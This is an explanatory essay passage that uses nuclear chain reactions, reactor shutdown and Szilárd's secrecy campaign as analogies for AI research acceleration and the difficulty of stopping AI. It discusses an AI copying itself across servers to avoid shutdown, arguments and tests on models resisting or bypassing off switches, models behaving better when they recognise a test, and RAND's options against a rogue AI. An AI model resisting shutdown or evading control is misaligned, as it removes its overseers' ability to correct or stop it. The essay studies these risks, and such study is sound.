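| 1.01 | About 21,000 |

At *k* = 1, called criticality, the reaction just sustains itself. Slightly below 1 it dies away, and slightly above 1 it keeps growing until something lowers *k*.

Whether anyone can intervene depends on how long a generation lasts. In a bomb, *k* may be close to 2 and a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second. Eighty doublings, enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium, take less than a millionth of a second. About 99.9% of the energy comes from the last ten generations, so there is almost nothing to detect until the reaction is nearly over. The reaction stops when the explosion pushes the uranium too far apart to sustain it.

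A reactor uses the same reaction, and it would be nearly as hard to control if all its neutrons appeared at the moment of fission. In a typical water-cooled reactor, each generation would then last about a ten-thousandth of a second. With *k* at 1.001, power would multiply by 2.7 every tenth of a second, or by about 22,000 in one second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons come from fragments of split nuclei, which release them some seconds later on average. As long as the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, their delay limits how fast it can grow. At the same *k*, power then takes about a minute to multiply by 2.7, which leaves time to insert neutron-absorbing control rods.

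Delayed neutrons give this protection only while *k* stays below about 1.0065. Above that, the immediate neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the reactor is "prompt critical". In 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod out too far by hand. Power surged within milliseconds, and the accident killed all three people there. At Chernobyl in 1986 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the rods needed about 18 seconds to go fully in, and their graphite tips at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The reactor blew up within seconds.

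### Chicago Pile-1

The first reactor built by people went critical on 2 December 1942, in a court under the stands of a disused football stadium at the University of Chicago. The physicist Enrico Fermi led the team, though only a few years earlier he had thought a chain reaction unlikely. The team stacked about 350 tonnes of graphite blocks with some 40 tonnes of uranium, mostly as oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to cause fission, and cadmium-covered rods absorbed enough neutrons to keep *k* below 1.

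George Weil, one of the physicists, drew the last rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, and Fermi compared it with a prediction worked out on a slide rule. The count levels off because a few uranium nuclei split spontaneously and supply a steady trickle of neutrons, each of which starts a chain that dies out. When *k* is below 1, the total is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

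A *k* of 0.5 therefore doubles the trickle of neutrons, 0.9 multiplies it by 10 and 0.99 by 100. Fermi could tell how close the pile was to criticality from how steeply the neutron count climbed. That afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and the count didn't level off. Fermi let the reaction run at about half a watt for less than half an hour, then ordered the rods back in.

Stopping the reaction was easy because *k* was only about 1.0006, and the power doubled roughly every two minutes. The team had still prepared several ways to stop it. One rod would drop automatically if the neutron count went too high, and it did so that morning because somebody had set the limit too low. Another rod hung from a rope, and a physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it.

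### When a stopped reactor still needs care

Control rods stop the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments of split nuclei keep producing heat. This decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power immediately after shutdown, 1.5% an hour later and around 0.5% after a day. For a reactor that makes 2,400 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 12 megawatts, enough to boil away several hundred tonnes of water a day.

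When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, control rods automatically shut down the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, as designed. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators, and most of the cooling failed. All three cores melted over the next few days, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

A computer cools down once its power is cut, so an AI system has no decay heat of its own, but shutting it down can still leave similar problems around it. Programs that the AI had installed on other machines would keep running after its operator switched it off. And if the AI was running something that has to keep running, such as a power grid, somebody would need to have a replacement ready, just as Fukushima needed working pumps after its reactors had stopped.

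### AI research as a chain reaction

An intelligence explosion, with each gain in AI speeding up the next, would resemble a pile going critical. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict a dramatic effect from automating AI research, with many years of progress at the current rate taking only months. As an argument about shutdown, the comparison has several premises:

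1. AI does a substantial share of the work of AI research.
2. More capable AI does more of this work, or does it faster.
3. The extra research makes AI more capable, by enough to set off a further gain at least as large. In nuclear terms, *k* is at least 1.
4. No other input, such as chips or experiments, runs short and stops the process early.
5. Each round is short compared with the time people need to notice and respond.
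6. So once the process is under way, AI could become far more capable than people before anyone stopped it.

People could accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. The third claim is much stronger, since AI can greatly speed up research without the process becoming self-sustaining. Suppose human researchers produce a steady stream of improvements, and each improvement lets AI contribute another one half as large. The formula from the pile gives 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. Progress would be twice as fast, but it would fall to zero if the humans stopped.

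The strongest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

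If progress is going twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 of every 2 units of progress. In the simple model of the pile, that makes *k* about 0.4, well short of criticality. But the model holds *k* fixed, and better AI might raise it, as if each fission pulled the control rod out a little further. Improvements also become harder to find, which would lower *k*. METR's estimate shows that AI is now speeding up research a great deal, but we can't tell from one measurement of speed which effect will be larger.

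The estimate also depends on METR's method, and other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that it is uncertain how far they apply to messier work.

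Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and which conclusions relied on the missing material, but readers cannot check those conclusions. METR warns that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

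The gap matters most for the fourth premise. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI.) The public therefore has METR's conclusion, which is some evidence that the process can continue, but not the reasoning behind it.

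### What could hold it back

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can keep the process going. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his discussion of this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, three weeks after METR's report came out. They disagree about a scenario in which the stock of chips is fixed and the amount of real-world data is roughly fixed. Better AI uses these more efficiently for research, which produces still better AI, and the gains continue over many orders of magnitude before they taper off. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

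Much of this disagreement is about how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute, which researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's figure implies if labour and compute for experiments matter equally. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The first step is to separate better methods from larger training runs, because AI improves through both. If the two used to contribute equally and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. The second step uses a standard formula from economics:

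research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With compute fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The speed-up in labour therefore has to be between four and nine times, and Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

If this is right, limited compute already holds back research a lot, since researchers who work ten times as fast only double the rate of progress. But in this formula, more labour always brings some more progress, and Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound very rapidly as AI improves.

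In a different formula, work that AI can't speed up puts a fixed limit on how much faster coding can raise output. Suppose a programmer spends half the day writing code and half deciding what to build, and neither task can replace the other. If AI made writing code instantaneous, the programmer could produce at most twice as much. Thomas Kwa makes this kind of argument about Anthropic's programmers, though it is his personal opinion and others at METR disagree. The limit disappears if AI also learns to decide what to build, but experiments would still need chips.

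Nobody has settled which formula describes AI research better. METR's result is some evidence that a strict bottleneck has not taken hold so far, because progress sped up and the growth of training compute did not explain it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after another tenfold increase in labour, and Erdil's doubts mostly concern that later stage.

### The length of a generation

The fifth premise is about time, and delayed neutrons are a better comparison here than the bomb. Some steps in AI research are slow. A chip factory takes years to build, pretraining a large model can take months, and an experiment may run for days or weeks. If each round of improvement has to wait for one of these steps, people have time to respond. Governments could lengthen the wait, for example by restricting the supply of chips.

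Erdil is in effect asking whether AI research can go prompt critical, meaning that its quick steps can sustain the process without the slow ones. Software changes take hours, and developers can improve an existing model without pretraining a new one. If these quick steps are enough, restricting new chips would come too late to matter. The proposed cap on research compute could still work because it would restrict the use of existing chips, which experiments run on.

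Even the fast version would be much slower than a bomb. Ten years of progress in six months is alarming, but six months is long enough for a government to order companies to stop, if it recognises what is happening and has prepared. The bomb comparison exaggerates the speed and makes the outcome seem better understood than it is. Physicists can calculate *k* for a lump of uranium before they assemble it, but no one has a comparable calculation for AI research. Fermi raised *k* in small steps with an instrument that showed how close he was to a self-sustaining reaction, and he could put the rods back. AI companies have only imperfect ways to measure how close they are to the equivalent point, and several are moving towards it at once.

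### If an AI is already out of control

People might miss their chance to stop an AI before it spreads. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that an AI trying to avoid shutdown could quickly copy itself to every server it had access to. Vermeer's study for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines what the United States could do in the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer considers only technical measures with global reach that one country could take alone at short notice, and describes their chances of success in words rather than probabilities.

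One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that induces damaging voltages in wires and electronics. At full strength, the pulse would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. But walls weaken it, and a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth of its strength. Nobody can know without trying it how much equipment would fail.

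Distance makes the AI harder to stop, because each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. The explosions would wreck power grids and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear states might mistake them for the start of a war and strike back. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

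Shutting down the internet would be less violent and might slow the AI's spread, but the internet has few central points of failure. Vermeer looks at three ways to shut it down.

- **Routing.** Large network companies tell one another which paths data can take. If nearly all the biggest ones withdrew their routes together, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other paths.
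- **Names.** The domain name system turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them American and the rest in allied countries, which makes this the more tractable target. Most lookups would fail after about a day. But people need the names more than computers do, and an AI could simply use the numbers.
- **Physical links.** Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. There are more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links, so Vermeer considers a complete disconnection on any useful timescale impossible.

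Any of these would disrupt banking, public safety and the control systems of essential industries without destroying the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet.

The last option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power that the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage, but they remain highly speculative. Tight human control might leave a hunter/killer AI too constrained to succeed, but if it had enough freedom to succeed, it might itself escape control. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal what it used.

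Vermeer doubts that even combining the options would be enough. He concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing that spread matters most. Planning would also help, because countries that had agreed on their roles beforehand could act together quickly and use less harmful local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre or region if they knew which machines the AI was using. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that licensing and monitoring compute could be another control, but that it would probably be too late for this once an AI is copying itself freely.

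## Whether the thing being shut down resists

Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would have to outwit its target, which nobody has to do with a reactor. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay where it is. An AI that sought power could study the people containing it and work against them. Sourbut listed this ability as "defence", but left open whether a machine would have a motive to use it.

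In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He said people would feel humbled even if this worked, but he did not say that a machine would resist. The remark comes in a passage on what he called irrational arguments, those of people who simply dislike the idea of a machine that thinks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless takes the remark to mean that Turing had little faith in the off switch.

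Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the off switch and protected itself. It would not need a wish to stay alive, only an objective that it could not reach once it was off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro had made a similar claim in 2008.

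### What the argument needs

Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how far it expects them to advance a goal.
2. It is less likely to reach the goal if people switch it off.
3. It has no other aim that outweighs the benefit of resisting.
4. It understands that people can switch it off, and what would prevent them.
5. It can take such a step without too much risk to the goal.
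6. It can also defeat whatever people try next.
7. So people could not easily switch it off.

The first two premises can be true of very simple systems. The third depends on the system's goals. The last three require capability, though not always the same kind. A chess program plays far better than any human and would lose if somebody unplugged it, but it represents only the board, so the possibility of being unplugged never enters its calculations. It lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate model of how gaining or losing power over people would affect a system's plans.

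*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a toy case from Russell in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell calls it a simple mathematical observation that the best plan includes pressing the button. He is right if pressing the button has no downside. Suppose the human would interrupt one trip in 100. Over 100 trips, the robot delivers 99 coffees if it leaves the human alone and 100 if it presses the button each time. But if the attempt to disable the human fails 2% of the time and ruins the trip, the robot delivers only 98, so it does better to leave the human alone. A more capable robot would fail less often, which is why the fifth premise matters.

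Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied to Russell in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This works for errands, but companies also want AI for jobs that never finish, such as defending a network. LeCun also argued that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without building in safeguards, which in effect denies the third premise. Russell answered that people can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave some of it out.

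The philosopher David Thorstad also challenges this premise in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that an AI may have many goals, possibly including respect for human wishes, and that self-preservation could serve one goal and damage the rest. The argument also has to cover the cases people worry about most, where the AI would cause a catastrophe by continuing to run, and a catastrophe would itself defeat many goals. Anyone who concludes that an AI would resist shutdown therefore has to specify what its goals would be and how much weight each would have, which the slogan about coffee does not do.

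### A machine that gains by being stoppable

Russell thinks the problem is giving machines a fixed objective, and he helped design an alternative. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human and switching off is worth 0, but only the human knows *U*. If the robot waits, the human lets it go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative.

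value of acting = average of *U*

value of waiting = (chance that *U* is positive) × (average of *U* when it is positive)

In Russell's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Rob gains 8 by letting Alice stop the booking, because she will do so exactly when it would have been a mistake.

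The gain shrinks as Rob becomes surer. In this table the average stays at 10 and only the spread changes:

| Rob's belief about *U* | Acting | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the worst case is −*a* and the best is *b*, the gain is *a*² / 2(*a* + *b*), as long as *b* is at least as large as *a*. In the last row, Rob still doesn't know how much Alice will like the hotel but is certain she won't dislike it, so her veto is worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also harm.

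The result depends on the human's choice giving the robot information. A lightning strike that might cut the robot's power gives it none, so the robot has reason to protect itself against lightning.

### When the machine stops deferring

People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works out how few mistakes are enough. Suppose Rob now believes that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth:

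0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*

This falls below 40 once *e* passes about 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, or say she wants something she doesn't, more often than that. For the less confident Rob, whose belief ran from −40 to 60, the same sum gives 18 − 26*e*, so he should keep asking unless Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time. A robot's willingness to be stopped therefore depends heavily on how confident it is in its own judgment. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, using a different mathematical framework, that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

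A robot that knows almost nothing about what people want can't pick useful actions to propose, so designers shouldn't just make it very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness is worse when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what it needs elsewhere, it might disable the switch, get that information, and then decide what to do.

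One could reply to Neth that a robot with good reason to think Alice is mistaken ought to overrule her. Neth accepts this if the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and now they have to get the robot's beliefs about those preferences right instead. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had similarly warned that a programming error in the robot's model of what people want could remove its reason to shut down. Neth also doubts that a real AI would always value learning, since some ways of making decisions under risk favour avoiding information.

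The AI may also know things the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example of an AI with code for deleting some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

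| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from agreeing and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. This best policy bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the AI has exactly the same goals as the human.

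The AI could always defer if it could tell the human everything it had seen. But Garber and colleagues show that letting the two communicate only a limited amount, or giving the human more information, can sometimes make the AI defer less. An AI that works much faster than people will often know more than it can explain in time, so this objection seems more relevant to advanced systems than the hotel example is.

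The design still has defenders. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal, but treats well-founded uncertainty as the strongest available reply. The objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but a suitably unsure machine might still defer most of the time.

### Whether today's systems have such aims

LeCun has said that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Neth, who takes the danger seriously, concedes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising a goal. The evidence from tests is mixed but mostly reassuring. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told seven current models to stop partway through their work, and the overall rate of non-compliance was between 0.8% and 3.6% in three settings.

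Thorstad accepts that some models sometimes resist shutdown and that some future ones probably will too, unless developers intervene. But Thorstad calls the evidence thin that an AI would resist even when continuing to operate meant catastrophe, because the leading study used one kind of task with nothing serious at stake, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. Today's models can describe what being switched off means, so their usual compliance is some evidence about their aims as well as their abilities. That evidence is weaker if they behave better when they recognise a test.

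More theoretical arguments try to show that resistance is likely in future systems. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their off switch. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, and not about whether it has tampered with the switch. Thorstad replies that a request to stop is a sign that something may be badly wrong, and that an agent that cares about human wishes will also mind defying them. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on the pavement, but drops it when told to. This argument is close to that of the off-switch game, and also assumes that the AI cares what people want and takes their objections as evidence.

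Training might fail to produce such an AI. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that many different goals would fit an AI's training equally well and lead to different behaviour only in new situations. They assumed that the AI was equally likely to have learned any of these goals. For each goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, they could construct several that favour staying on, so they concluded that resistance was likely. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not wonder whether they may steal an unattended albino snake, and current models also apply what they have learned to new cases. That seems right about ordinary cases. It is harder to say whether an AI would apply the lesson "stop when asked" in a situation unlike anything in training, and people would have few chances to test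 this safely.

Some researchers would rather remove an AI's motive to resist shutdown than rely on it having good values. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its own operation, so the second premise does not hold for it. It also passes up chances to do more good by running longer, and Thorstad argues that this loss could be large.

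### Companies as machines with a fixed goal

Any resistance to closing a coal-fired power station comes from people and companies, not from the station itself. In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law to end coal power by 2030. The German company RWE, which had opened a coal plant there only a few years earlier, brought an international arbitration claim for about €1.4 billion, which it later withdrew. From 1989 to 2002 oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding cuts in emissions.

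In a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Russell draws on this history to suggest thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit. In his view, the industry has human components but "functions as a machine", and it has outwitted the rest of humanity. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* applies the concept of an agent, something that perceives and acts, to corporations as well as robots.

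Most of the premises fit an oil company. It pursues profit, closure would reduce that profit, its managers understand this, and they can hire lawyers and lobbyists. Unlike contamination, they also change tactics when governments respond. It is reasonable to say the company resists, if "resist" means taking steps to make stopping harder and adapting them to the opposition. The example also supports Russell's point that a badly chosen objective can do harm without malice or a survival instinct.

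The fossil fuel industry's resistance is much weaker as evidence that an AI would resist. In Hesse's terms, the shared feature has to produce the outcome in the same way in both cases. A company resists through people who want to keep their pay and jobs, and those people can also refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Carlsmith notes that corporations are still limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a fully non-human organisation would not be. The industry also did not win by superior intelligence alone, since many voters wanted cheap fuel.

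Governments can also pay a company to stop. Germany agreed to give RWE €2.6 billion for closing its lignite power stations early, and RWE accepted because its goal was to make a profit, not to burn coal. A similar bargain might work with an AI if somebody else could finish its task, but it would fail if the AI's goal required the AI itself to keep running.

The comparison is most direct when the resistance comes from the companies that make AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. OpenAI and Meta were among its opponents, and the governor vetoed it. The opponents also objected to much else in the bill. But a government that ordered a halt to AI development could expect lobbying and lawsuits even if every model shut down when told to.

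## Who is able to act

A government can order only the people it has power over to stop, and they may not be the ones who could cause the harm. The cases can be sorted by whose decision is enough to cause the danger and whose is enough to prevent it.

### Best shots, sums and weakest links

In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, sorts global public goods into three classes, depending on whose effort counts. Public goods are things that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a world without smallpox.

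For a "best shot" good, one country's effort is enough. Americans developed polio vaccines for Americans, and the rest of the world then used them. Anomaly (2009) gives asteroid defence as an example in a review of Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. According to Barrett, the country with most to gain from such a good will probably pay for it if its own gain would exceed the whole cost, even if everyone else free-rides. A country in the path of an asteroid would easily meet that condition. The law might not stop it either. A treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, but according to a University of Reading blog post, Russia has indicated it would probably "launch first, litigate second".

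Cutting emissions is the standard example of a "summation" good, for which only the total of all contributions matters. Monaco emits too little to make a difference, and no country can solve the problem by cutting its own emissions alone, though China, the United States and India together produce more than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

A "weakest link" good, such as smallpox eradication, depends on whoever does least. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and if Somalia had failed to stop it, the disease could have spread again. The eradication programme cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and it saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year.

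| Danger | Whose decision can cause it | Who can prevent it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Nobody's | One state with a suitable rocket | Best shot |
| Global warming | No single emitter's | The main emitters together | Summation |
| Another nuclear-armed state | Any state that can get the material | All such states, or whoever controls the material | Near weakest link |
| An AI that nobody can contain | Any developer able to build it | All such developers, or whoever controls the chips | Weakest link |

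Bomb-making doesn't fit perfectly, because nuclear restraint can fail partially, whereas a single surviving outbreak can undo the eradication of a disease. When Pakistan built the bomb, the world became more dangerous, but the restraint of Sweden and Japan was still worth having.

Who has to act to prevent harm from AI depends on the danger. If the danger is one system that nobody can contain, a single developer can cause the disaster, so every capable developer has to refrain. If it is a rising volume of fraud and propaganda, the harm depends on total use, and one company's restraint removes only that company's share, much as with emissions. Hoping that good AI will protect people from bad AI relies on a best shot, because one developer that found a reliable way to make AI safe could share it with all the others. People who disagree about whether one cautious company does any good are often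 thinking of different dangers.

AI also moves between classes as capability spreads. Suppose one developer is two years ahead of everyone else. For those two years, its decision alone can cause or prevent the danger. Once four others catch up, any of the five can cause it, and all five must refrain to prevent it. If somebody then publishes the weights of a comparable model, everyone with enough chips to run it must refrain too, and a halt by the original five achieves much less. Control of the chip supply reduces the number of decision-makers, since a few suppliers could in effect decide for all their customers.

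### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

A small group of physicists tried to hold back a dangerous technology while few people could yet develop it. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist in London, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

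Szilárd was in New York when he heard about uranium fission in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons, and physicists did not yet know whether it released any. Szilárd asked Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and promised to cable him if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable followed, and the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea.

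In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilárd and Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait. Then they learned that the French had just announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was the crucial figure.

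The campaign nearly succeeded. Another émigré, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to the French. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that secrecy would work. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, agreed too, and his office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

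Joliot's group refused. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They also feared that if others published first, they would lose credit and money for research on nuclear power. The request had come from two refugees of no great standing, and Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. When the French did their first neutron experiment, only the Columbia group was doing anything similar, but both the French and Fermi believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem.

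In April the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia papers also came out. That same month the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Columbia withheld its finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves, wrongly rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this mistake set them back. American physicists held back the idea that a reactor could make plutonium. By that summer a committee was screening papers for the journals, and some did not appear until 1946. APS News (2024) describes letters recording the discussions that preceded publication. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed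 that American journals had stopped printing fission research, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace, which concluded that Szilárd's success was limited or ambiguous at best, though his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship. That seems fair, but the secrets that physicists kept in 1940 were closer to a working bomb than the one that got out in 1939. There were also fewer independent people left to persuade, since Germany had occupied France and two of Joliot's closest colleagues had escaped to England. Censors could also stop papers at the journals.

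### The unilateralist's curse

The French had some selfish reasons to publish, but this kind of restraint is fragile even when everybody means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each wants what is best for all, estimates whether the action would help, and sometimes gets it wrong. A harmful action still goes ahead if just one member is too optimistic about it, even if the group's average estimate is about right.

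Let *p* be the chance that any one member wrongly goes ahead, and *N* the number of members. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so:

chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Independent deciders | If each has a 1% chance of going ahead | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the total risk below 10% with 20 deciders, each could have only about a 0.5% chance of going ahead.

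The formula assumes that people err independently, but AI developers may not. If they all relied on the same safety test, adding developers would raise the risk less than the table suggests, but a flaw in the test could mislead all of them at once. Commercial rivalry would raise *p*, because a developer might go ahead despite thinking that doing so was harmful.

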